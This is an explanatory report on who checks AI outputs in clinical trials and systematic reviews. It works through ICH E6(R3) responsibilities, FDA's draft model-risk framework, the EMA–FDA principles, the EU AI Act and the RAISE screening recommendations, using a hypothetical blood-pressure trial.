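# Who checks the output of AI tools in clinical research, and how well the checking works

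## Roles in clinical research and what it means to check an AI output

Clinical research is the study of health and treatment in people. Its best-known method is the clinical trial, in which researchers give participants a treatment under a written plan, record what happens, and usually compare them with a group that receives a placebo or an existing treatment. In a systematic review, researchers collect the published studies on one question and work out what they show together. Both methods involve a lot of reading, copying, sorting and writing, and people now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools for some of it.

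Many of the newer tools are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and answer written instructions with text. Others are statistical models that rank hospitals or flag odd values in a database. Part of their appeal is the prospect of lower costs. Developing a drug can cost more than a billion dollars, and trials account for a significant part of that, according to the 2026 review *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to its *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, though such submissions also cover laboratory work, manufacturing and the period after a drug reaches the market.

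An AI output is any classification, extracted value, flag or piece of text that a model produces and a person may use. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person looks at the output before anyone relies on it. How well this works depends on what the reviewer does with the output and what kind of mistake it contains.

### Who does what

An international standard, good clinical practice (GCP), governs clinical trials. Its current European text is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). ICH is the council in which regulators and drug companies agree on shared rules.

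The sponsor is the company or institution that takes responsibility for starting, managing and financing a trial. The investigator, usually a physician, is responsible for running it at one site. Either may hire a service provider, such as a contract research organisation, to do part of the work. An ethics committee, an independent body of medical and non-medical members, reviews the trial plan and consent documents to protect participants, and no one should enrol before it approves them. A monitor follows the trial for the sponsor and checks a site's reported data against its original records. A data manager maintains the trial database and follows up on missing or contradictory entries. A medical writer drafts the trial's documents, from the plan to the final report. A systematic reviewer finds, selects and combines the published studies on a question.

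The guideline's glossary defines the sponsor, investigator, service provider and ethics committee, but not data managers, medical writers or systematic reviewers, who are often the first to handle an AI output. A systematic review in a journal falls outside GCP because the guideline covers medicine trials whose results are meant for regulators.

### One trial from start to finish

In a hypothetical trial, a company wants to know whether its new drug for high blood pressure works. It will enrol 400 participants at 20 hospitals and give 200 of them the drug and 200 a placebo.

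Before anyone designs the trial, a systematic reviewer looks for earlier studies of similar drugs. The search may return thousands of titles and abstracts, most of them irrelevant. An AI tool can rank or reject them, and can later pull numbers from the remaining papers. The sponsor's team then writes the protocol, the document that sets out the trial's objectives, design, methods and statistics. The team uses LLMs to draft passages and simplify the eligibility criteria (the rules on who may take part), and statistical models to estimate how many suitable patients each hospital has. The ethics committee receives the protocol and the consent form, which an LLM may also have helped write.

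Next, during recruitment, staff at each hospital search patient records for people who meet the trial's criteria. An LLM can read the same records and judge each criterion. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) maps AI tools across the stages of a trial and rates the evidence for each use from 0 to 8, on a scale that the paper introduces and describes as unvalidated. Recruitment and eligibility scored highest, at 6. One recruitment tool, TrialGPT, cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. But the tests behind that score were user studies or simulated screening, and none took place in a running trial.

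During data collection, a nurse measures a participant's blood pressure and writes the value in the hospital record, which is the original, or source, record. Someone copies the value into the trial's case report form, and from there it goes to the sponsor's database. The data manager looks for gaps and contradictions and sends questions, called queries, to the hospital. AI tools can write those queries, flag departures from the protocol, estimate which hospitals are likely to have problems, and pick out possible side effects from free text. Wójcik and colleagues gave data management and monitoring 3 out of 8 and safety surveillance 4. The evidence on safety surveillance comes mostly from general drug-safety work outside trials.

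Statisticians then compare the two groups, and a medical writer turns the results into a clinical study report, which combines the clinical description and the statistics. LLMs can draft much of the prose.

Research on LLMs concentrates on two of these stages, analysis and recruitment. *Large Language Models Across the Clinical Trial Lifecycle* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies from January 2023 to August 2025. Analysis accounted for 40.8% of them and recruitment for 31.0%. Four studies (5.6%) covered the conduct of the trial, when the data are collected. Only 25 of the 71 reported any evaluation by people.

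Staff also use AI tools that no one has approved. For example, a coordinator might paste part of a patient's record into a public chatbot to get a summary, and neither the sponsor nor the monitor would see it. Wójcik and colleagues suspect that this may be the most common failure. They give no figures, and the practice would be hard to count because it leaves no trace.

### Reading, verifying, approving and answering

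When colleagues say that someone "reviewed" an AI output, they may mean one of four things. The person may have read it and found it sensible. They may have verified it by comparing it with its source or with an answer from someone who worked independently. They may have approved it, which means deciding that it can go forward, often with a signature. Or they may be accountable for it, which means they will have to explain and put things right if it turns out to be wrong. Accountability stays with its holder even when someone else, or a tool, does the task.

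Suppose an LLM drafts the safety section of the blood-pressure trial's report, and one sentence gives 11 cases of dizziness on the drug and 4 on placebo. The sponsor's physician finds this plausible because dizziness is a familiar side effect of drugs that lower blood pressure, the drug group has more of it, and neither number looks odd for a group of 200. She signs without opening the table of side effects, which shows 17 cases on the drug. She has approved the sentence and is now responsible for it, but no one has verified it. Reading more slowly would not have revealed the error, since 11 is as plausible as 17. She needed to compare the sentence with the table.

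Her signature does not reveal the gap. In the European Medicines Agency text, a signature shows the signer's will and lets others establish who signed. The US rule on signed electronic records, the eCFR's *§ 11.50 Signature manifestations*, also requires the record to state what the signature means, "such as review, approval, responsibility, or authorship". That wording separates approval from responsibility, but "review" could still cover anything from a quick read to a line-by-line comparison. The four words are only examples, so an organisation could presumably have its staff sign for "verified against source" when that is what they did.

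Monitoring uses more precise terms. The guideline lists source data review and source data verification as separate activities. To verify data, a monitor compares reported values with the hospital's own records. The comparison is often partial, because monitors may work from samples and concentrate on the data that matter most to the result. Staff who verify an organisation's AI outputs may also check only some of them, so it matters how many they check and which ones.

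Writing about AI tends to conflate these activities. For example, *Responsible Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Research Professionals*, a 2025 white paper from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals (ACRP), describes the "human-in-the-loop" as a person who validates the output of a high-stakes tool and also remains responsible for it. But a person can be responsible for an output without having validated it, as the physician with the dizziness count is.

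### Three kinds of error

The dizziness count is a false statement. An LLM learns to predict the next word from patterns in text, so it can produce a fluent, confident sentence that is untrue, which is called a hallucination. ACRP's paper describes a popular, unnamed LLM that repeatedly produced the claim that Russia had sent 49 bears into space. At first it cited news articles that did not exist. In a later test it cited four real sources, but one was a NASA article that did not mention bears, and the other three discussed the claim as a well-known AI mistake. A checker who confirmed only that the references existed would have missed the error in the later test.

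An output can also be accurate on every fact and wrong in its conclusion. Suppose a participant in the blood-pressure trial faints, spends two nights in hospital under observation and recovers fully. An AI tool summarises the episode accurately but labels it non-serious. The label is wrong because, under the European Medicines Agency guideline, an unfavourable medical event that requires admission to hospital counts as serious even if the patient recovers fully. Comparing the summary with the hospital record would not reveal the error, since the facts match, so the checker has to know the definition and apply it.

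Markey and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, write sections of trial protocols. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, reports that the sections scored above 80% for relevant content and medical terminology, but 40% or less for clinical reasoning and for transparency and references. The low scores rose to about 80% when the system could draw on regulatory guidance and a public trial registry. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its scores do not indicate how well current models perform. The gap between terminology and reasoning is still worth knowing about for anyone who checks drafts, because a quick reader probably notices correct terminology first.

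Omissions are the hardest errors to see because, unlike false statements and wrong judgements, they leave nothing in the output to look up or dispute. Wójcik and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a coordinator has a public chatbot summarise a long source document before completing a screening note. The summary is plausible, and every sentence in it could be true, but it leaves out an exclusion criterion. To notice the gap, the coordinator would have to read the whole document against the full list of criteria, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

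If an ineligible patient enters the trial because of an omission, a monitor may find the mismatch later, as the sponsor does in that sketch. But when a matching tool passes over an eligible patient, no one at the hospital opens the record and the patient never hears of the trial. Wójcik and colleagues call this error "largely invisible".

### Measuring the tool and measuring the checker

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of relevant items that a screening method keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant items that it rejects. The detection rate is the share of errors in the AI outputs that the person checking them catches.

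Suppose the literature search for the blood-pressure trial returns 1,000 records, 50 of them relevant, and an AI tool sorts them like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Tool keeps | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant records | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Irrelevant records | 190 | 760 | 950 |

The tool's sensitivity is 48 out of 50, or 96%, and its specificity is 760 out of 950, or 80%. It makes 192 errors, keeping 190 records that it should have rejected and rejecting 2 that it should have kept. A reviewer then reads the 238 records that the tool kept and removes 171 of the 190 that do not belong. Her detection rate is 171 out of 192, or 89%, but she misses both of the wrongly rejected studies because she does not read the rejected records. If one of those studies reported a serious harm, the high detection rate would not make up for missing it.

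All of these measures require a correct answer for comparison, which is seldom available in everyday work. In one example that ACRP's contributors collected but did not verify, human screeners found 32 relevant articles in a set of more than 1,000. An AI tool picked 142, and a researcher removed 65 that were not original research, leaving 77. The screeners missed at least 45 articles if all 77 were relevant, but most of the 77 were wrong picks if the screeners were right. The published account does not establish which is the case, or how many relevant articles both missed. The researcher corrected only wrong inclusions, which were visible in the tool's list.

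To measure a detection rate, researchers therefore have to plant known errors among the outputs or have other people independently repeat the whole task. Without doing either, a sponsor or hospital knows how many errors its reviewers caught but not how many they missed. The measured rate also doesn't hold permanently, because people may check a tool less closely because it usually works (automation complacency) or follow its suggestion despite available evidence against it (automation bias).

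## Who is responsible under the rules for clinical trials

When a reviewer in a clinical trial misses an error in an AI output, the sponsor or the investigator is responsible for the result, depending on whose task it was. ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)*, which the ICH regulators adopted on 6 January 2025, divides the work between them.

In the EU, the principles of the ICH E6(R3) guideline and its Annex 1, which contains the detailed duties, took effect on 23 July 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's web page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. Annex 2, which covers decentralised trials and trials that use real-world data, applies from 15 January 2027. In the US, FDA published the text as final guidance on 9 September 2025, according to a timeline on The CRC Toolkit, a blog about clinical research. FDA guidance is advice, so the binding duties in US trials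 come from federal law and regulations. The UK timed its adoption of E6(R3) to coincide with its amended clinical trials regulations, which took effect on 28 April 2026.

### What sponsors and investigators can hand over

A sponsor may transfer any or all of its trial tasks to a service provider, and an investigator may delegate tasks to staff or outside parties. Both "retain overall responsibility" for those tasks under the guideline's tenth principle.

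Suppose the company testing the blood-pressure drug hires a contract research organisation to run the trial database, and that firm uses an AI tool to write queries. The company needs a written agreement on the tasks it has transferred, and it keeps any task the agreement leaves out. It should assess the firm's suitability beforehand and have access to information such as the firm's procedures and performance figures. It also oversees important work the firm subcontracts. If the queries come from another vendor's AI service, the company may have to oversee a supplier it did not choose.

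The investigator has similar duties at the hospital. She should make sure the people she delegates to are qualified and know the relevant parts of the protocol, and keep a record of who they are. When the sponsor proposes a service provider for one of her tasks, she makes the final decision on whether the provider is suitable, and she remains responsible for the task. So if the blood-pressure company offers all 20 hospitals an AI service that searches patient records for eligible people, each investigator can turn it down. An investigator who accepts it is responsible for the patients she enrols with it.

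The natural reading of ICH is that an investigator cannot delegate a task to an AI tool. ICH refers to delegating to "persons or parties" whose qualifications and training the investigator has to check, and a chatbot has no qualifications in that sense. On this reading, a coordinator who screens records with a chatbot is still the one doing the screening. The investigator delegated the task to her and oversees her, and the chatbot is part of her equipment.

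### What the investigator endorses

The investigator should ensure that the data her hospital reports to the sponsor are accurate, complete, legible and on time. The data should match the source records, or someone should explain the difference. She should also review relevant data from elsewhere, such as central laboratory results, when these could affect a participant's eligibility, treatment or safety.

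The investigator should "review and endorse" the reported data at milestones agreed with the sponsor, such as an interim analysis. The passage does not specify what the review involves. With 20 participants, six visits each and 50 values per visit, one hospital in the blood-pressure trial would report 6,000 values. The investigator could endorse them after comparing every value with the hospital record, comparing a sample, or looking through a summary on a screen. If an AI tool had copied the values from the record into the case report form, her endorsement would cover its mistakes too, however she had reviewed the values.

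Medical decisions about participants are the responsibility of a qualified physician (or, where appropriate, a dentist) who is an investigator or sub-investigator. When a participant has a serious adverse event, the investigator should report it to the sponsor immediately, with an assessment of whether the drug caused it. Qualified staff may do the reporting, and an AI tool might draft the assessment, but the investigator remains responsible overall for the participants' safety and for meeting the reporting requirements.

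### How general duties reach AI tools

The ICH guideline's principles, its chapter on the investigator and its provisions on sponsor oversight do not mention AI. ICH meant the text to be "media neutral" and to stay relevant as technology changes, so it refers to computerised systems in general, which on any ordinary reading include AI tools that handle trial data. These systems should be fit for purpose, and sponsors may need to validate them (test that they do what the trial needs) to a degree that depends on the risk.

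An investigator's duties depend partly on who installed the system. If the sponsor supplied it, the investigator should make sure that staff use it as the protocol or trial instructions specify, and tell the sponsor when someone's access should change or end. If the hospital installed it specifically for trials, the guideline's requirements for computerised systems apply to the hospital, in proportion to the risks to participants and the importance of the data.

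A hospital-wide AI tool, such as one that writes notes during ordinary consultations, is not installed specifically for trials, so the requirement about trial systems does not apply to it directly. But if its notes become source records for a trial, the investigator is still responsible for their integrity, because her duty to protect data applies "irrespective of the media used".

The use of an unapproved chatbot is easier to judge, because the guideline calls for measures to protect participants' confidentiality and for secure access that staff can trace to an individual. A coordinator who pastes part of a patient's record into a public chatbot is unlikely to meet either requirement. If the incident could have a significant or lasting effect on the trial data, the investigator should report it to the sponsor and, where applicable, to the ethics committee.

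Under the guideline, sponsors should identify risks across the trial's processes, including its computerised systems. For each risk, they should consider how likely the harm is, how easily it could be detected, and how it would affect participants or results. Detectability is important for AI outputs because omissions are much harder to notice than false statements. A sponsor following the guideline would therefore rate the risk that a matching tool misses eligible patients higher than its frequency alone suggests.

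### FDA's method for rating a model's risk

ICH does not explain how to judge whether a particular model is good enough for a particular task. A more detailed proposal is FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance from January 2025. It covers models that produce information or data to support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA proposes seven steps:

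1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, which is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and discuss any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the context of use.

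Model risk, in the third step, is the possibility that an output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. FDA bases it on two factors, which the sponsor rates separately. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how significant the harm from a wrong decision would be. Model risk rises when either rating does.

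FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant was observed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The sponsor now wants to use a model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. The prediction alone determines who goes home, and a participant wrongly rated as low-risk could have the reaction far from treatment.

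In a contrasting example from manufacturing, a camera system with an AI model checks whether every vial of drug B contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also independently measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

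A human check could lower model influence for the same reason, provided it adds evidence of its own. A physician in the drug A trial would add evidence if she studied each participant's laboratory values and recorded her judgement before seeing the model's, but very little if she just saw "low risk" on the screen and clicked to confirm. This follows from FDA's definition of influence. FDA's own example of lowered influence relies on measuring vials, not on someone reading the model's output.

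Even a very good check does not change the decision consequence. FDA has sponsors rate the consequence from the question alone, regardless of how they use the model, and a participant wrongly sent home is in the same danger whether a model or a physician made the mistake. Adding an independent physician would presumably lower the drug A model from high risk to medium, like the camera system, but no further.

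The rating determines how much a sponsor has to show. FDA may request minimal information for some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for a full description of the inputs, outputs, structure and parameters, the reasons for choosing the approach, and the data used to train and tune the model. It also expects stricter performance criteria for high-risk models. FDA also has a say in the rating, and it encourages sponsors to discuss both the rating and the plan with the agency early.

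### What the draft leaves out

FDA's draft does not cover drug discovery. It also excludes AI that companies use for operational efficiency, such as for internal workflows, resource allocation and writing regulatory submissions, but only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results.

The condition is hard to apply to drafting because a sponsor can't know beforehand which drafts will contain an error that matters. An LLM that corrects the grammar of the blood-pressure trial's report is doing operational work, but if the same LLM writes the safety section and gets the dizziness count wrong, the submission contains a false safety result. A cautious sponsor would therefore apply the condition based on what the text contains and treat any passage that reports results as potentially covered by the guidance. FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure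 to ask the agency.

Using AI in a way the guidance doesn't cover does not reduce anyone's responsibility. FDA says in the draft that the use of AI must comply with all applicable requirements, including those on clinical trials. It adds, in a note on drug-safety work after approval, that sponsors remain responsible for compliance "regardless of the technology utilized".

By mid-2026 FDA had not finalised the guidance, and its drug centre's AI page still described it as a draft. The agency has also lost several of the people in charge of its AI work, including the commissioner, Marty Makary, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft lists as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau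 that it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide efforts.

The drug centre may also publish further guidance. In July 2026 it added a supplement on software assurance to its list of planned documents, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. The supplement would deal with AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations. Software assurance means establishing that a system works as intended, so the supplement could cover some of the everyday trial tools that the 2025 draft leaves out. The list has 85 documents, and the centre is not obliged to publish any of them.

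### The EMA and FDA principles

EMA and FDA have also agreed on ten short principles, published in January 2026 as EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. They cover AI that generates or analyses evidence at any stage from laboratory work to the period after approval. Several repeat ideas from FDA's draft, such as a clear context of use and oversight in proportion to model risk. The ninth adds scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation once a tool is in use.

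Under the eighth principle, which matters most for human review, performance assessments should cover "the complete system including human-AI interactions". A sponsor that follows it has to assess the quality of the results after people have worked with the outputs, as well as the model's accuracy.

A physician's review can make an AI tool's output more or less accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool labels 100 adverse events in the blood-pressure trial as serious or non-serious and gets 10 wrong. A physician reviews the labels, corrects 6 of the 10, and changes 2 correct labels to wrong ones. Six labels are now wrong, so accuracy has risen from 90% to 94%. If she had corrected only 1 and still changed 2 correct labels to wrong ones, accuracy would have fallen to 89%. The sponsor can tell whether her review helps only by assessing the tool and the physician together.

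The principles do not set a minimum for the combined result, describe a way to test it, or specify who must carry out the assessment. The document never mentions sponsors or investigators, and most of its sentences have a technology or an activity as their subject ("AI technologies adhere to relevant legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity, and regulatory standards"). These omissions may be because EMA and FDA intended the principles as a foundation for later guidance. For now, a sponsor has to combine the eighth principle with ICH's guideline to work out that it is responsible for the assessment.

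### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

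Most tools in the blood-pressure trial would stay outside the high-risk class even then. The Act lists the areas in which it treats AI as high-risk, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and the list does not include the development of medicines. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A model that the sponsor builds only to analyse trial data may qualify for this exemption. A general-purpose chatbot does not, because its maker sells it for all kinds of work. Using it to draft a study report would still not make it high-risk. The main exception is software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that reads scans to decide on a participant's treatment. Such software is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it.

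### What a tool's vendor owes

Under ICH's guideline, a vendor that carries out trial activities as a service provider should have appropriate quality management and report to the sponsor any incidents that might affect participants' safety or the trial's results. An existing quality system that wasn't designed for clinical trials can be enough if it is fit for purpose. Where applicable, the sponsor should obtain the vendor's agreement to keep the essential records and to admit monitors, auditors and inspectors.

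A company that uses its own model to search hospital records for the blood-pressure trial clearly fits this description. It is less clear whether a company that sells the hospital a chatbot subscription does. Its product is used in trial work, but the company may not know that the trial exists and has not agreed to do anything for it. An inspector who found a problem would go to the investigator or the sponsor. What the investigator or sponsor could demand of the vendor would depend mostly on the contract.

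In its draft, FDA asks sponsors of high-risk models for details of the model's structure and development data. A sponsor that licenses a model has these only if the vendor discloses them. In the tenth of their principles, EMA and FDA call for clear information on a tool's performance, limitations, underlying data and updates, but they don't say who must provide it. A sponsor would do well to agree with the vendor on who will provide this information before signing a contract, and to require notice before the vendor changes the model, since test results from an earlier version may not hold for the new one.

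### How much checking is enough

ICH guidelines leave few trial duties without a responsible party. A sponsor keeps any duty it has not transferred and remains ultimately responsible for those it has transferred. If a trial has several sponsors and their agreement does not assign a particular duty, all of them are responsible for it.

The rules are much less definite about how much checking is required. ICH calls for "appropriate" oversight in proportion to the risks and the importance of the data. FDA asks for safeguards "commensurate with the AI model risk", and the joint principles call for "proportionate" validation and oversight. None of the three documents sets a share of AI outputs people must verify or a detection rate they must reach.

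ICH has good reason not to set a fixed share of work to be checked, because trials differ so much that any one share would be wasteful for some tasks and dangerous for others. It also expects sponsors to adjust their checking as they learn. For example, a monitor who finds many discrepancies in a sample of a hospital's data may need to check a larger sample. The drawback is that two companies could use the same tool for the same task, with one checking every output and the other 1 in 50. Both could call their checking proportionate, and neither would know until an inspection whether the inspector agreed.

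The ICH guideline has sponsors set acceptable ranges in advance for important risks, where relevant, and look for a systemic problem when the trial goes outside them. Sponsors could also set such a range for AI errors. The blood-pressure company, for example, could decide before the trial that no more than 2% of the AI-labelled adverse events in a verified sample may be wrong, and stop using the tool if the figure is higher. ICH does not mention this use, and the company would still have to choose the 2% limit and the sample size itself.

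The table applies the rules to the blood-pressure trial. The last column follows from ICH's division of duties, but most of the third column reflects the company's and the hospitals' own decisions about who would check. The exceptions are the ethics committee and the monitors.

| Task | Who does it | Who checks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier studies | Systematic reviewer with an AI screening tool | A second reviewer | Sponsor, for having enough evidence to justify the trial; the authors, if they publish the review |
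| Writing the protocol | Sponsor's team with an LLM | Sponsor's physician and statistician, then the ethics committee | Sponsor |
| Matching patients to the eligibility criteria | Hospital coordinator with an LLM | Investigator; a monitor verifies that enrolled participants are eligible; no one checks the patients whom the tool passed over | Investigator |
| Copying blood pressure values into the case report form | Hospital staff with an AI extraction tool | Monitor, often on a sample | Investigator |
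| Finding odd values and writing queries | Contract research organisation with an AI tool | The organisation's data manager; the sponsor oversees the organisation | Sponsor |
| Choosing which hospitals to visit | Sponsor's data scientist with a statistical model | Lead monitor | Sponsor |
| Judging whether an adverse event is serious and whether the drug caused it | Investigator, with an AI summary of the hospital record | Sponsor's physician | Investigator for the report; sponsor for the continuing safety evaluation |
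| Writing the clinical study report | Medical writer with an LLM | Sponsor's physician and statistician | Sponsor |

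## Checking AI-assisted literature screening and data extraction

Two people review earlier studies for the blood-pressure trial separately and then compare results. An AI tool can take over part of this work in screening (deciding which records are relevant) and data extraction (copying details from the chosen papers into a table). Extraction errors are easier to find than wrongly rejected studies, because a checker can compare the table with the paper, whereas a rejected study is among thousands of records that no one plans to open.

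### Screening by two people

Reviewers usually screen in two rounds. They first read titles and abstracts to reject clearly irrelevant records, then read the remaining papers in full. In the traditional process, as described in *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026), two trained researchers complete each step independently. They discuss any disagreements or ask a third person to decide.

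Suppose a reviewer rejects a relevant trial because its abstract reports only heart attacks, and the blood pressure results she needs are in the full paper. If her colleague keeps the trial, they notice the disagreement and both check the trial again. If he rejects it too, the trial is left out of the review and no one notices.

One person screening abstracts alone misses more relevant studies than two people do. In rapid reviews, which teams produce under time pressure, a single author often screens the abstracts. Single screening has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, according to Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. If two people each missed 13% of relevant studies and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same study 1.7% of the time (13% of 13%). The true figure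 is probably higher, because an unclear abstract can mislead both.

Double screening is slow. Two people who each screen 5,000 abstracts make 10,000 decisions before reading any full papers, and a full review often takes more than a year.

### Four ways to use a screening tool

Suppose the search for the blood-pressure trial returns 5,000 records, 100 of them relevant, and the reviewers have a tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity (all invented numbers). The tool keeps 95 of the relevant records and 490 of the 4,900 irrelevant ones, for a total of 585. It discards the other 4,415, including 5 relevant ones. Whether anyone can find those 5 depends on how the reviewers use the tool.

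| Arrangement | What people read | Errors they can see | Errors they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ranks the records and people stop early | The top of the list | Irrelevant records near the top | Relevant records below the stopping point |
| AI is the second reviewer | All 5,000 records | Any error on which the person and the tool disagree | Errors that both make |
| AI excludes and people check what it keeps | The 585 kept records | Wrongly kept records | Wrongly discarded records |
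| AI decides and people audit | A selection of records | Errors of both kinds within the selection | Errors of both kinds outside it |

When a tool ranks records, a reviewer starts by screening a small batch. The tool learns from her decisions, moves the records most like the relevant ones to the top, and updates the order as she continues. She stops when relevant records have become rare, for example after 200 irrelevant ones in a row. Suppose 100 of 5,000 records are relevant, and she stops after screening 585 and finding 95 of them. The other 5 are among the 4,415 she hasn't screened. If they were spread evenly, there would be one in every 883 records, so a run of 200 irrelevant ones is weak evidence that she has found them all.

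Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE), a set of recommendations from an international group of review specialists, calls such stopping rules "largely overconfident". The quotation comes from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary by Nested Knowledge, which sells review software. Safer methods, which try to keep as many relevant records as possible, save less time.

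If the tool is the second reviewer, a person and the tool each screen all 5,000 records separately, and someone settles the disagreements. A person who misses 13% of relevant studies finds 87 of the 100. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, it also rejects about 5% of the 13 missed studies, so on average both miss fewer than one study. In the worst case, all 5 of the studies the tool misses are among those 13, and the review misses 5 studies instead of 13. Flemyng and colleagues suggest that this arrangement could reduce the risk in rapid reviews.

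The benefit depends on how carefully someone settles the disagreements. The tool keeps about 500 records that the person has rejected, and only about 12 are relevant. A tired reviewer who has checked 50 false alarms in a row may dismiss the rest unread. She also has to record her own decisions before seeing the tool's, because people tend to defer to suggestions.

A tool that excludes records saves far more reading. People read 585 records instead of 5,000 and can remove the 490 irrelevant ones, but they cannot recover the 5 relevant studies the tool excluded. A single reader who missed 13% of the remaining 95 would lose another 12 and find 83, compared with 87 if she had screened everything herself. She might miss fewer on a shorter list, and a second reader would recover most of the 12, but checking at this stage cannot raise sensitivity above the tool's 95%. Reviewers could still truthfully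 write that people checked every record the tool kept.

In the last arrangement, the tool makes the decisions and people audit them. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, give the example of a continually updated review of public health measures against the effects of climate change, which a government needs quickly. If the tool performs well enough, it could decide on titles and abstracts, "with disagreements flagged and ability to audit all decisions". If not, it would only make suggestions and the review authors would decide. Flagging disagreements requires a second set of decisions, so presumably a person or another model would also screen some of the records.

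The reviewers can audit every decision, but they can find a wrongly rejected study only if they open its record. A random sample of 200 discarded records would have about an 80% chance of containing none of the 5 wrongly rejected studies.

It also matters which studies the tool misses. Flemyng and colleagues mention tools trained or tested only on English-language or open-access papers. If such a tool rejected 5 trials from Japan and China, the review could reach the wrong conclusion about how the drug works in East Asian patients, even with a sensitivity of 95%. Missing 5 trials at random would probably do less harm.

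### The joint position of four review organisations

Good clinical practice does not govern systematic reviews in journals, so the organisations that publish reviews set their own rules. In November 2025, Cochrane (health care), the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care, with a strong tradition in nursing) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint position statement on AI. Flemyng and colleagues wrote the statement, and journals of all four organisations published it.

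Authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. They may use a tool if they can show that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. ICH places a similar burden of proof on sponsors and investigators in a trial.

Review authors have to justify using an AI tool for their own review, because a tool that screened drug trials well may do badly on studies of exercise for high blood pressure, whose abstracts describe the treatment in many different ways. They can rely on published evaluations, with more confidence when the topics are similar, or on a justified use of the tool in a comparable review. If they are still unsure, they may need to pilot the tool on their own material and then decide whether the saving is worth the effort.

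Authors must also report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements". This covers decisions on which studies are eligible, assessments of bias, extracted data, and text that summarises the strength of the evidence. Reviewers who make every decision themselves must therefore still report a tool if they see its suggestions. AI that only improves spelling, grammar or structure generally doesn't need to be declared, though journals may have their own policies.

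The report should give the tool's name, version, date of use, purpose and limitations, the justification for using it, and any interests the authors have in it. Where practical, authors should publish the inputs and outputs, including prompts, and describe how they verified the outputs. They should decide while writing the protocol whether to use AI, before they know what the tool will find.

*What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) lists reasons to reject a tool, including a lack of published validation in a relevant context, performance claims that rest only on the developer's studies, and no way to monitor or audit the outputs. Authors also have to judge each function separately, because a platform may use different AI systems for screening and extraction, and good results from one are no evidence about the other.

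Nine of the statement's 13 authors also helped write RAISE, so the statement is not an independent endorsement of the recommendations, but it does make them matter to anyone who wants to publish with these organisations. The recommendations may also have influence beyond these organisations. The US National Academies are updating their 2011 standards for systematic reviews in a project called *Finding What Works in Health Care*, and Thomas and Hair proposed in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the project's committee adopt the same expectations.

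### Validating the tool or verifying its output

RAISE has changed since the statement appeared. The group published one paper in September 2024 and a set of three in summer 2025, and has updated the set twice since then, according to Thomas and Hair. The statement's authors worked from a draft of version 2.1 and told readers always to use the latest version. Cochrane reproduces tables from the March 2026 guidance, which sorts uses of AI into five categories:

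- Acceptable for use: reviewers may use the outputs directly if they account for limitations and biases.
- Human verification required: a person must check the outputs, typically by reading all of them and correcting them where necessary.
- Requires validation within the review: reviewers may use the outputs if they test the tool in the review itself and find it adequate, for example comparable to people.
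- Exploratory and supplementary use: the outputs may provide ideas or a starting point, or add to an established method without replacing it.
- Not acceptable for use: the outputs have such serious limitations that no one should rely on them.

According to Thomas and Hair, a person needs to verify a protocol drafted by an LLM, while AI that screens records, extracts data or assesses study quality needs to be validated within the review. Nested Knowledge reports that RAISE rules out using LLMs to combine results across studies.

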